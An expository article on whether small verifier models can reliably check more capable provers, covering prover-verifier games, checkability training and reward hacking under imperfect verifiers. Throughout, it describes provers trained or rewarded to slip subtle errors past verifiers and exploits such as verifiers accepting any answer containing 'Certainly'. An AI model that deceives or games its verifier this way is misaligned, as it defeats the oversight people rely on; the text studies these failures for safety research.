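# Can a small verifier model stay reliable as the prover it checks grows more capable?

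## What provers and verifiers do, and what reliability means

A prover is a model that writes an answer, and a verifier is a model or program that judges whether that answer is correct. Developers often want the verifier to be much smaller than the prover, but as the prover improves, the verifier may become unable to catch the mistakes that remain.

Researchers have often tested provers and verifiers on grade-school math word problems. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released 8,500 of them, each of which a bright middle-school student could solve. In one, Mrs. Lim's cows gave 68 gallons of milk yesterday morning, 82 gallons yesterday evening, and 18 gallons fewer this morning than yesterday morning. She sells all but 24 gallons at $3.50 a gallon, so her revenue is $616. Suppose a large model subtracts the 18 from the evening's 82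 instead of the morning's 68. It then gets 64 gallons for this morning, 214 in total, 190 sold, and $665 in revenue. Every calculation in that solution is right, so a verifier that only redoes the arithmetic will accept it.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used verifiers, some with a thousandth or less of the prover's pretraining compute (the amount of calculation that goes into a model's initial training). The difference in strength between the two models is the capability gap. Researchers measure it by compute, model size or how well each model does the task.

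The most obvious reason to accept such a gap is to save compute. Cobbe and colleagues had their prover write 100 solutions to each test problem and had the verifier score all of them, so the verifier had to process a lot of text. They also found that a large prover with a small verifier did significantly better than a small prover with a large verifier. To explain this, they suggest that the small verifier may often rely on coarse heuristics that separate one particular prover's good solutions from its bad ones. Those heuristics may not work on a different prover's solutions.

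Cost matters even more when the verifier supplies the reward in reinforcement learning. In this training, a model produces many outputs, the verifier gives each one a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The cycle repeats thousands of times, so a small model can score far more of the outputs than people could by hand.

Even when money is no constraint, a verifier may have to be weaker than its prover. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, note that developers often use the strongest available models as verifiers, but that no stronger model exists to check the strongest prover. The people who oversee that prover may also be less knowledgeable than it is. Kirchner and colleagues treat the small verifier as a stand-in for such people, which lets an experimenter widen or narrow the gap between verifier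 and prover at will. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, directly study the case where a human user must decide whether to accept the conclusion of an argument they could not have produced.

A small verifier would have little hope of checking a more capable prover unless judging an answer sometimes took less skill than finding it. Factoring a large number, for example, is much harder than checking the factors. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, a 260-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, the work took about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time, spread over roughly two weeks on many processors in parallel, and Lu put the cost at about $414,000. As Scientific American's *Was this record-setting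 encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explained, anyone can check the result by dividing RSA-260 once by the 130-digit number Lu posted and seeing whether it goes in evenly.

Division gives the same verdict no matter who supplied the number, which matters more for this question than how little computation it takes. Even a vastly more capable factoring program could not produce a false factor that passes.

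Most tasks have no check this clean. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei places tasks along a range by how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to do. A sudoku is slow to solve and quick to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, while finding out whether it is healthy would take years. For a word problem, checking the final number is trivial with an answer key, but without one the verifier has to follow the reasoning, which for the problem about Mrs. Lim's milk comes close to solving it again.

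### Counting a verifier's mistakes

Completeness means that the verifier accepts an honest prover's correct solutions. Soundness means that it rejects every incorrect solution, including those written to deceive it. Kirchner and colleagues define both properties strictly and then relax them, since no one can expect a neural network to be perfect. Relaxed completeness requires that the honest prover usually be right and that the verifier accept most of its correct solutions. Relaxed soundness requires that the verifier accept few incorrect solutions under attacks that a limited amount of optimisation can find. They count only attacks by provers of the same model family as the honest one, because users need to know whether to trust a system of a certain size and training. Soundness in this sense is relative to a class of provers, and a larger prover changes the class, so soundness has to be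 measured again.

Suppose a prover answers 1,000 problems and gets 800 right. A verifier then accepts or rejects each answer.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 720 (true positives) | 80 (false negatives) | 800 |
| Answer is incorrect | 40 (false positives) | 160 (true negatives) | 200 |
| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

The verifier accepts 720 of the 800 correct answers, a true positive rate of 90%. It accepts 40 of the 200 incorrect ones, a false positive rate of 20%, and rejects the other 160, a true negative rate of 80%. Filling in such a table requires a ground-truth label for every answer, which is a trusted record, independent of the verifier, of whether the answer is correct. In the word-problem experiments, the label comes from comparing the final number with an answer key. A solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning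 therefore counts as correct, a flaw that Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge.

A user mostly wants to know something else: given that the verifier accepted this answer, how likely is it to be right? Let p be the prover's accuracy, T the rate at which the verifier accepts correct answers, and F its false positive rate. An answer is both correct and accepted with probability pT, and both incorrect and accepted with probability (1 − p)F. The chance that an accepted answer is correct is therefore

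pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

With the numbers in the table, this is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.04), or about 95%. Zhou and colleagues measure the same quantity for each problem. They have a prover write 64 answers, discard those the verifier judges incorrect, and compute the share of the remaining answers that are correct.

The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds. Before checking, the odds that an answer is right are p to 1 − p, and acceptance multiplies them by T/F. In the example, the odds start at 4 to 1, and acceptance multiplies them by 4.5 to give 18 to 1. If T equals F, acceptance provides no information about whether the answer is right.

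The accuracy of accepted answers depends on both the prover and the verifier, so a claim about the verifier has to rest on F and T themselves. Suppose the prover improves until it is right 95% of the time, but its remaining mistakes are so subtle that the verifier now accepts 95% of them. The odds that an answer is right start at 19 to 1, the verifier multiplies them by 0.90/0.95, and they end at 18 to 1. Accepted answers are as accurate as they were before the prover improved, but the verifier now makes them very slightly less accurate than the prover's unfiltered answers. On problems so hard that the prover is right only 10% of the time, even the original verifier, with its false positive rate of 20%, leaves two in three accepted answers wrong. If the prover sets out to be wrong, p is zero and every accepted answer is wrong.

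### Three kinds of pressure

F depends on which incorrect answers the verifier checks, and that depends on how people use the verifier, so F is not a fixed property of the verifier.

The least demanding use of a verifier is to judge a fixed set of outputs. Zhou and colleagues, for example, took eight answers per problem from each of 15 models, half of them correct where possible, and recorded the verdicts. This procedure does not search for the verifier's weaknesses. If one incorrect answer in 10,000 has a feature that always gets it accepted, a test on 1,000 incorrect answers will miss the feature about 90% of the time.

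Picking the best of many samples is harder on the verifier. In the simplest version, the prover keeps answering until something passes. More attempts make it more likely that some answer will pass, but for any one problem, the formula above gives the chance that the passing answer is correct, however many attempts it took. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, conclude that false positives limit the accuracy of this method whatever the computing budget. They tested it on two sets of programming problems whose unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's behaviour) cover only part of what the program should do. Once they penalised wrong acceptances, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Part of the reason is that the problems that need many attempts tend to be those where p is low, and the formula shows that a passing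 answer is less likely to be correct when p is low.

In the other common version, the prover writes a fixed number of solutions and the user takes the one with the highest score. This search can turn up the verifier's errors. Suppose one solution in 1,000 is wrong but scores higher than any correct one. A batch of 100 contains such a solution about 10% of the time, and a batch of 1,000 about 63% of the time. Cobbe and colleagues saw something similar with their smaller verifier. Performance improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then declined, which they attribute to solutions that fool the verifier. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports a milder version of this. As the number of samples grows, more problems have a correct answer among their samples, but common ways of picking it out, such as majority voting or a model that scores the candidates, do not always improve as much.

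A verifier is under the most pressure when its score is the reward that a prover is trained to maximise. Sampling does not change the prover, so rare mistakes that the verifier wrongly accepts stay rare, but reinforcement learning makes them more common by rewarding them. A kind of mistake that a test of 1,000 answers would probably miss can become the prover's normal way of answering. An incorrect output that the verifier scores highly and the prover can learn to produce repeatedly is called an exploit. Reward hacking occurs when the verifier's score keeps rising during training while true quality stalls or falls. A low false positive rate on a fixed test set is therefore weak evidence of how well a verifier will work as a reward.

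A verifier is reliable if its false positive rate stays low on the answers the current prover produces, under the pressure its users apply, and it still accepts most correct answers. The last condition rules out a verifier that rejects everything, which is sound but useless.

### From interactive proofs to trained verifiers

The idea that a weak party might check a strong one predates language models. In 1985 László Babai, and independently Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, introduced interactive proofs into complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. In these proofs, an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power exchanges messages with an honest verifier of limited power. Completeness and soundness come from this work, where soundness must hold against every possible prover.

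In a classic example, a prover claims that two networks of dots and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the dots turns one into the other. The verifier has no quick way to tell. It secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles the labels, and asks the prover which network it started from. If the networks differ, a powerful prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same apart from their labels, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which one it came from, so any prover, however capable, has only a half chance of being right. The chance that a false claim survives 20 rounds is less than one in a million. This guarantee comes from the verifier's secret random choices and the structure of the problem, so it holds however capable the prover is.

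Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, applied the arrangement to machine learning by letting neural networks learn both roles. They restate the old requirements as error rates. With a suitable prover, the verifier should be able to reach zero false negatives, and no prover should be able to cause a false positive. Kirchner and colleagues later tried the arrangement with language models.

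A trained verifier can aim at that standard, but there is usually no proof that it meets it. Researchers instead measure its false positive rate against the provers they have tried. Zhang and colleagues point out that people judge model-based checkers by average performance, which can hide systematic failures, whereas a proof of soundness limits the chance of accepting each false claim whatever the prover does. Repeating the check also helps much less with a trained verifier. In the network example every round is a fresh test, but a trained verifier that misreads a solution once will tend to misread it again, because the error comes mostly from what it has learned rather than from chance.

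Opinions differ on what could replace the missing guarantee. Some think adversarial training, in which the verifier learns from a prover's attempts to fool it, is enough to keep a small verifier reliable. Others are more pessimistic and expect a prover in training to eventually find and exploit the gaps in any verifier much weaker than itself. A third group thinks a verifier can stay reliable only if it improves along with the prover. Still others would change the task so that the prover has to give its answer in a form that even a weak verifier can check.

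## The case that adversarial training keeps a small verifier reliable

When a prover fools a verifier and a ground-truth label shows that the solution was wrong, developers can train the verifier to reject similar solutions. The prover then has to find another trick. People who think adversarial training is enough expect each new trick to be harder to find than the last, until fooling the verifier takes more resources than any realistic prover has.

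A small verifier can reject any solution it can't follow, so it doesn't have to judge everything a capable model might write. Honest provers rewarded for acceptance will then learn to write solutions it can follow, and a dishonest prover will have to hide its mistakes in the same plain style. On this view, the verifier can stay far weaker than the prover as long as it gets good at checking solutions written in that style.

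### Why the verifier has to commit first

Anil and colleagues turned this idea into a game about yes-or-no questions. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, and the prover is rewarded when the verifier answers yes, whether or not that is true, so their goals conflict only when the correct answer is no. Each player moves by choosing a whole strategy, such as the weights of a neural network, which it then uses on every problem.

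If the prover has to choose first, the verifier can use any information in the prover's messages to work out when the answer is really no. The prover therefore does best to send messages that contain no information. Anil and colleagues call this outcome "flood-the-zone", after the disinformation tactic.

If the verifier chooses first, it has to fix a rule for what it will accept, knowing that the prover will look for the best way to beat that rule. A rule that accepts some false proofs will attract exactly those proofs, so the verifier does best with a rule that accepts only valid ones. The prover's best reply is then to give a valid proof whenever there is one. Anil and colleagues proved that, with this order of play, the players are in equilibrium exactly when the verifier is complete and sound. (In equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy, given who moves first.)

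The verifier must also choose its strategy before either player sees the problem, since otherwise it could choose to always give that problem's answer. If both players choose their strategies at once, a complete and sound pair is still an equilibrium, but so is a pair in which the verifier ignores the prover, because neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone.

To see whether neural networks would find the good equilibrium, Anil and colleagues used a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares with a small plus sign somewhere in it. The verifier had to say whether the plus was blue, but it could see only part of the grid, so it relied on the prover for where to look. Through training, the verifier learned to look where the prover pointed and accept only if it found a blue plus there. When there was no blue plus, the prover pointed to the most convincing patch it could find, and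 the verifier rejected it.

High accuracy during training would have been weak evidence of soundness, because the verifier might have been picking up on a "tell", some accidental habit in the prover's messages. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and went on training the prover against it. They also used a powerful optimiser to search directly for messages that the verifier would accept. The frozen verifier still rejected every false claim from the improved prover and 99% of those from the direct search. A verifier that had trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected none. (Their tables label these figures precision, but the text also calls them specificity, another name for the true negative rate, and only that reading fits the perfect recall reported beside them.)

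This is close to what the optimists need, since a limited verifier stayed sound while its opponent kept improving. But the task has a simple, conclusive check, much like testing a proposed factor by division. The verifier only had to discover that looking at the right spot settles the question, and a small model may have no such check for a solution written in English. Even on this task, Anil and colleagues note, the verifier might accept false proofs that their searches missed.

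### The same game with written solutions

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to math solutions written by language models. One prover plays two roles, depending on its instructions. In the helpful role it earns reward by convincing the verifier of correct solutions, and in the sneaky role by convincing it of incorrect ones. The verifier gives each solution a score v between 0 and 1, and its utility is

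R_V = −½ E[l(v_h, c_h)] − ½ E[l(v_s, c_s)].

Here E is the average over problems, and the subscripts h and s mark the helpful and sneaky solutions. The value c is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, and the loss l is zero only when the score equals c. The prover's utility is

R_P = ½ E[r(v_h, c_h)] + ½ E[r(v_s, 1 − c_s)].

The second input to the reward r is 1 if the solution fits the prover's role and 0 if it doesn't. The reward must be higher for any solution that fits the role than for any that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, it must increase with the score.

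The theorem is that the verifier and the two provers are in an equilibrium with the verifier moving first if and only if completeness and soundness hold. The "if" direction has a short proof. When both conditions hold, the verifier gives the helpful prover's correct solutions a score of 1 and every incorrect solution a score of 0, so its loss is zero. The helpful prover already has the highest possible reward. The sneaky prover gets a score of 0 for any wrong solution, so it can't gain by writing a different one.

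For the other direction, suppose the players are in equilibrium. The verifier's loss must be zero, because it chose first and could have chosen to be a perfect classifier. The helpful prover must solve every problem correctly, because otherwise it could get a higher reward by giving a correct solution. The verifier must give those correct solutions a score of 1, because a lower score would make its loss nonzero. It must also score every incorrect solution 0, because otherwise the sneaky prover would write one that scored above 0, and the verifier's loss would again be nonzero.

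The proof assumes that the verifier could be a perfect classifier. Anil and colleagues likewise assume that the verifiers the player can choose from include one that is complete and sound. When a small model checks a much larger one, whether such a verifier exists is most of what is in dispute. The theorem is still useful because it shows that if a sound verifier is available, the game rewards the players for arriving at it.

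Real training departs from the theorem's other assumptions too. The theorem assumes the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, but a language model can represent only some of these functions, and its output is partly random. Training is not guaranteed to find the perfect optimum that the theorem describes, and Kirchner and colleagues aim only for an approximate, local one. The theorem also assumes that the prover always plays its best response. In practice, the prover trains for only some thousands of steps, so the verifier learns from weaker attacks.

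The result of Anil and colleagues restricts provers to deterministic messages and verifiers to mixtures of deterministic rules. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that without these restrictions, some problems have a valid protocol, but reaching an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for having found one. Hammond and Adam-Day also note that training usually minimises a verifier's average loss. Unless that loss reaches zero, the verifier can still accept false proofs every time on a few problems.

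### One round of checkability training

Kirchner and colleagues took both models from the GPT-4 family and trained them lightly on mathematical text. They added about 100,000 synthetic problems to the grade-school set, then trained the prover on one half of the combined set and the verifier on the other.

Each round begins with the verifier. It reads pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect, and gives each a score V, which in practice can be any number. The loss for a pair is

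−log σ(V(correct) − V(incorrect)),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the correct solution is 2 points ahead, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it is 2 points behind, the loss rises to 2.13. Because only the difference matters, a small extra penalty keeps the scores centred around zero.

In the first round, all these solutions come from the untrained prover. In later rounds, solutions from earlier provers replace some of them, with an equal share from each earlier round and equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The total per problem stays the same. The verifier restarts from its original weights each round, so only the mixture carries over. Since old exploits remain in the mixture, each new verifier has to learn to reject them along with the latest ones. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier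 Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the same work, an exploit that worked in one round no longer convinces the next verifier, which forces the prover to try something else.

The prover then trains by reinforcement learning, with a role assigned at random for each problem. In the sneaky role, its instructions are to introduce a subtle flaw, supposedly as a study aid, and not to point it out. The prover writes a batch of solutions for each problem, and the training program subtracts the batch's average score from each solution's score. If a solution scores above average, its reward is that difference when it fits the role and the negative of that difference when it doesn't. Every other solution gets −1, regardless of role or correctness.

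Suppose a batch contains four solutions with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, which average 0.5. The rewards in each role would be as follows.

| Solution | Score minus average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, incorrect | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| B, correct | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| C, incorrect | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| D, correct | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

This reward puts so much weight on convincing the verifier that, in the helpful role, the correct solution D earns no more than the incorrect solution C. In the sneaky role, the correct solution B earns more than the incorrect C, which breaks one of the theorem's rules. Kirchner and colleagues did this on purpose, because training went better than with a reward that put the role first.

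In the main run, the prover's phase ends when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. Those solutions then go into the next verifier's training data.

### What happened over the rounds

The verifier in the main run had a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Within each round, the prover became steadily more convincing in both its helpful and sneaky roles, and the sneaky role eventually caught up with the helpful one. But catching up took more training steps as the rounds went on. Because the two roles shared one set of weights, they could have been interfering with each other, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers. These also needed more steps against later verifiers.

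The sneaky prover's mistakes also changed. An early solution about a student who takes three exams in three hours adds 45 and 90 to get 110, then subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33. A round 3 solution about painting an apartment is clear and orderly except that it divides 1,150 square feet by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. Because of that error, the two flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and each pay $100 instead of $75.

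OpenAI gives another pair of examples, from a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A sneaky solution from round 1 multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36, an error a calculator would catch. One from round 3 calculates Shawna's age as 3 times 5, or 15, and her father's as 75. The arithmetic is correct, so the verifier has to detect that the solution used the wrong number, as with Mrs. Lim's milk.

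To measure this change, Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate small portions of each sneaky solution for validity. The average rating rose over the rounds, while the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low. The solutions still contained flaws that GPT-4 could find, but less was wrong with the rest of each one. This fits the optimists' account, in which the verifier learns to catch obvious errors and leaves the prover only the subtle ones. It also means the verifier's job gets harder each round.

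Kirchner and colleagues also tested how well the verifier picks the best of many samples. For each problem, they gathered n solutions from the current helpful prover, half of them correct, and checked whether the one the verifier scored highest was correct. Because the share of correct solutions was fixed, a more accurate prover couldn't improve the result just by solving more problems. The verifier's choices improved over the rounds, but the incorrect solutions were the helpful prover's errors, not solutions designed to mislead the verifier. Each round's verifier also judged solutions from that round's prover, so some of the improvement may have come from clearer solutions.

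All of these results come from one set of fairly standardised grade-school problems, and Kirchner and colleagues had a known answer for every one. Training requires those answers, both to teach the verifier which solution in a pair is correct and to determine, for the prover's reward, whether a solution fits the prover's role. But a developer who already has all the answers doesn't need a verifier to check final answers, so the method is valuable only if the verifier stays reliable on problems without known answers. Kirchner and colleagues expect that training on a diverse set of problems could achieve this, but they did not test it.

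### Whether people can check the solutions too

Since the small verifier was partly a stand-in for human overseers, Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether its training helped people judge solutions. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution, with no calculator or scratch paper. The solutions came from the helpful prover at the end of each round, from the starting model, and from another prover trained only to get correct answers. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions and worked for at most four hours, to limit learning and fatigue. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

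Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly in later rounds. By the end they judged them about as well as the starting model's solutions, even though the prover had become much better at the problems. The prover trained only for correct answers became harder to check. It started solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

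This is good evidence that training against a small verifier keeps honest solutions readable, at least for problems of this kind. The main study doesn't show whether people can catch sneaky solutions, because the incorrect solutions it used were honest failures. The only human results on sneaky solutions come from an earlier pilot with 10 contractors, who had a minute per solution. Their accuracy fell over the rounds, and the paper's abstract presents this as a finding. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. If the decline is real, relying on people to catch what the small verifier misses looks less promising.

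### The accuracy cost, and an attempt to avoid it

The helpful prover was less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. According to OpenAI, checkability training improved accuracy about half as much as training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives final accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the prover trained only for correctness.

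A reward that treats a correct but unconvincing solution like D as a failure can be expected to cause some loss. The helpful prover's accuracy also fell towards the end of each round, possibly because it shared its weights with a sneaky prover that was learning to write incorrect solutions. A developer under commercial pressure may not accept a loss of this size, so the method might go unused even if the verifier it produces is sound.

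Ordinary reasoning models show signs of a similar tension. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models the opening part of a larger model's reasoning and measured how often they could then solve the problem. Across 12 larger models, the more accurate ones tended to write reasoning that helped the small models less, with a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and helpfulness. The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th for helpfulness. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness, so an accurate model can still write reasoning that a weaker one can use. Helping a small model finish a problem is different from letting it check the answer, although the paper found that the first partly predicts the second in mathematics and logic.

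Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the tax could be avoided by using one model to find the answer in whatever way worked best and another to rewrite its working so that it was easy to check. Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver only for correct answers, then kept it fixed while they trained a translator to rewrite its solutions, again in two roles. The faithful translator has to keep the solver's answer and convince the verifier. The sneaky translator sees the right answer and has to argue for a different one. Kim and Lee prove a theorem like the earlier one, in which equilibrium also requires the translator to be faithful to the solver.

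On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. Kim and Lee's own version of the older method, in which one model does both jobs, reached only 22.3%. Translation lost almost no accuracy, but a large loss would have been surprising, because the faithful translator is given the solver's final answer and told to end with it. The 22.3% is also a poor estimate of how much accuracy the older method loses, because Kim and Lee used different models and changed several parts of the training. They suggest that their prover may have done badly partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

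There is little evidence on whether the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee ran eight rounds but plot only the first two. The sneaky translator needed more steps in the second round than in the first. They did no human test. Their verifier had 1.5 billion parameters and their translator had 7 billion, a far smaller gap than in the main run of Kirchner and colleagues.

In one of Kim and Lee's sample problems, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. The solver correctly adds 42 and 126 to get 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator writes down 42 and 126 and then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition, while the sneaky translator writes down the same two numbers and gives the answer as 126. To tell them apart, a verifier has to notice what the question asks and do the missing sum itself.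 Kim and Lee describe the faithful version as getting straight to the point, but it omits the step a weak verifier most needs.

A translator also doesn't correct the solver's mistakes. When the solver is wrong, even a faithful translator has to defend the wrong answer, just as a sneaky one does, so the system still relies on the verifier to reject it. The translator may remove a reason not to use checkability training, but it doesn't strengthen the case that the verifier is sound.

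### Later evidence

No larger replication of the work by Kirchner and colleagues seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest is Kim and Lee's small reproduction, which produced the 22.3% figure. In its fourth round, the sneaky prover failed to become as convincing as the helpful one, even after eight passes through the data, and Kim and Lee stopped there. OpenAI describes this as the point at which training is finished. But the same thing would happen if the small sneaky prover had stopped learning, and Kim and Lee report no separate attack on the final verifier that could distinguish the two explanations.

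*SPC* (2025) adopts parts of the idea by training a critic against a sneaky generator. The generator, built on a model with 7 billion parameters, rewrites single steps of a solution, and the critic has to recognise the flawed ones. To check that a rewritten step is flawed, a language model repeatedly completes the solution from both the original step and the new one. The new step counts as wrong only if the original leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the new one never does. This labels each step for the critic without human marking, but it requires known final answers.

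Small verifiers may also start from a better position than the grade-school experiments suggest. In one experiment in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to 198 graduate-level science questions before a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which had received no adversarial training. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 runs, or 6.1%. When Sonnet also knew that the verifier was a smaller model and was instructed to keep up a convincing defence, the number rose to 18, or 9.1%, but the difference could be chance. However, Sonnet was only following instructions. Reinforcement learning would have rewarded whatever it did in those 12 or 18 runs, and the experiment did not measure how often Haiku would have been fooled after that.

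*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compares a frozen verifier with an updated one under that kind of pressure, although only in a toy setting. A search procedure made small changes to candidate programs for 250 steps, always moving to the version that the verifier scored highest. With a frozen verifier, the programs' true reward levelled off at 0.178. When the experimenters used real outcomes to correct the verifier each round, true reward reached 0.297 and was still rising at the end. By then, the corrected verifier was scoring the search's programs too low. The same search reached 0.869 with a sound verifier. The corrections made the verifier harder to exploit, but it still judged programs by shallow features, and more examples could not teach it distinctions that those features didn't capture.

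## The case that a prover in training will exploit a weak verifier

Reinforcement learning makes any rewarded answer more common, including incorrect ones that the verifier accepts. Pessimists therefore expect that, even if a weak verifier rarely accepts incorrect answers at first, a long enough training run will lead the prover to produce such answers regularly.

Kirchner and colleagues rewarded their sneaky prover for convincing the verifier of wrong answers, but a prover without a deceptive role can learn the same exploits because they earn reward. This assumes that the prover's samples sometimes trigger the verifier's mistakes, since training can't reinforce an exploit the prover never produces.

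*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites work predating today's verifiers in which models trained against a learned approximation of the true goal eventually overoptimised the approximation. Answer keys and unit tests are sometimes wrong too, although many developers assumed they would be hard to game in this way.

### Random errors mostly slow training down

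Suppose first that the verifier's mistakes are random. It accepts each correct answer with probability T and each incorrect one with probability F, whatever the answer looks like, so the prover can't learn to trigger a mistake.

GRPO, a common training method, subtracts the average reward of a batch of answers to the same problem from each answer's reward, much as Kirchner and colleagues did with their verifier's scores. Answers that end up above zero become more likely, and answers below zero become less likely. If acceptance earns 1 and rejection earns 0, a correct answer earns T on average and an incorrect one earns F. For a prover that is right with probability p, the average reward is

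pT + (1 − p)F = F + (T − F)p.

Subtracting this average leaves

- for a correct answer, T − F − (T − F)p = (T − F)(1 − p)
- for an incorrect answer, F − F − (T − F)p = −(T − F)p.

A perfect verifier would have given 1 − p and −p. Random errors therefore multiply the whole learning signal by T − F. Since T is 1 minus the false negative rate, this factor is

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate.

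The verifier tabulated earlier, with T at 90% and F at 20%, has a J of 0.7. If the prover is right 80% of the time, its correct answers get a push of 0.14 instead of 0.20, and its incorrect ones get −0.56 instead of −0.80. Training still moves in the right direction, but with 30% less force. (Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards in the batch, which changes the size of the push but not its direction.)

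Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies over a whole training run. When J is above zero, incorrect answers gradually die out. When it is zero, the prover drifts, and when it is negative, incorrect answers take over. They confirmed the pattern by corrupting the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model as it learned to write Python. On their account, random noise changes how fast a prover learns but not where it ends up.

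That conclusion assumes unlimited training. Developers also usually add a penalty that keeps the prover close to its original behaviour. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the penalty stays the same while noise weakens the signal, the prover settles at a lower accuracy than it would without noise, though still above where it started.

Experiments show that provers can often tolerate a lot of random noise in their rewards. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on Python problems and sometimes reversed the rewards of an entire batch. Reversing up to 20% of batches lowered performance by less than 1 percentage point on average, and reversing 30% lowered it by about 2, although the uncertainty was wide enough to allow larger losses. Performance fell substantially when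 40% or more were reversed. Reversing whole batches is a mild form of noise, because the wrong updates are exact opposites of the right ones and tend to cancel out. Corrupting individual answers or test results at a rate of 10% lowered performance by 3 to 5 points.

Tolerance for wrong labels also depends on the model and the subject. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models kept improving at mathematics and science with up to 70% of labels corrupted, but on graph problems they got worse at 50%, as Llama models did. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports no safe level of noise, with measurable losses at 20% to 30%. The kind of noise may explain much of this disagreement. According to Gupta and Joshi, the wrong labels in the second paper were the model's own wrong answers, so training rewarded mistakes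 the model already tended to make.

### Errors the prover can learn to trigger

The derivation of J assumed that every incorrect answer has the same chance of acceptance. Suppose instead that a prover writes 1,000 answers, of which 800 are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of those. Of the 200 incorrect answers, it rejects 198 and always accepts the other two, which are exploits that share some feature that fools it. The false positive rate is only 1%, and J is 0.89, better than before. But the average reward is 0.722, so correct answers score 0.178 above it on average, while exploits score 0.278 above it. Training therefore reinforces an exploit more strongly than the average correct answer. As ordinary mistakes disappear, exploits make up a growing share of the remaining mistakes, and the false positive rate rises towards 100%.

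The exploit earns more reward than correct answers here only because the verifier rejects a tenth of the correct ones. If it accepted them all, both would earn the same reward. This is a problem for a small verifier that tries to stay sound by rejecting whatever it can't follow. Until honest provers learn to write solutions it accepts, each correct solution it rejects strengthens the incentive to exploit it.

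Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, directly compared the effects of random and systematic verifier errors. They trained two models to do sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The verifier was a program that had the right answers, and they introduced one type of error into it at a time. The table gives each model's accuracy on 500 new problems after training. Before training, the two models got 20.6% and 16.2% right.

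| Error planted in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of incorrect answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers written in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

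When the verifier wrongly rejected one format, it did little harm because the models learned to use another, but wrongly accepting near misses stalled progress. By about step 50 the verifier was accepting almost everything, so every answer in a batch earned the same reward. Subtracting the average then reduced each reward to zero, which left the models with no training signal.

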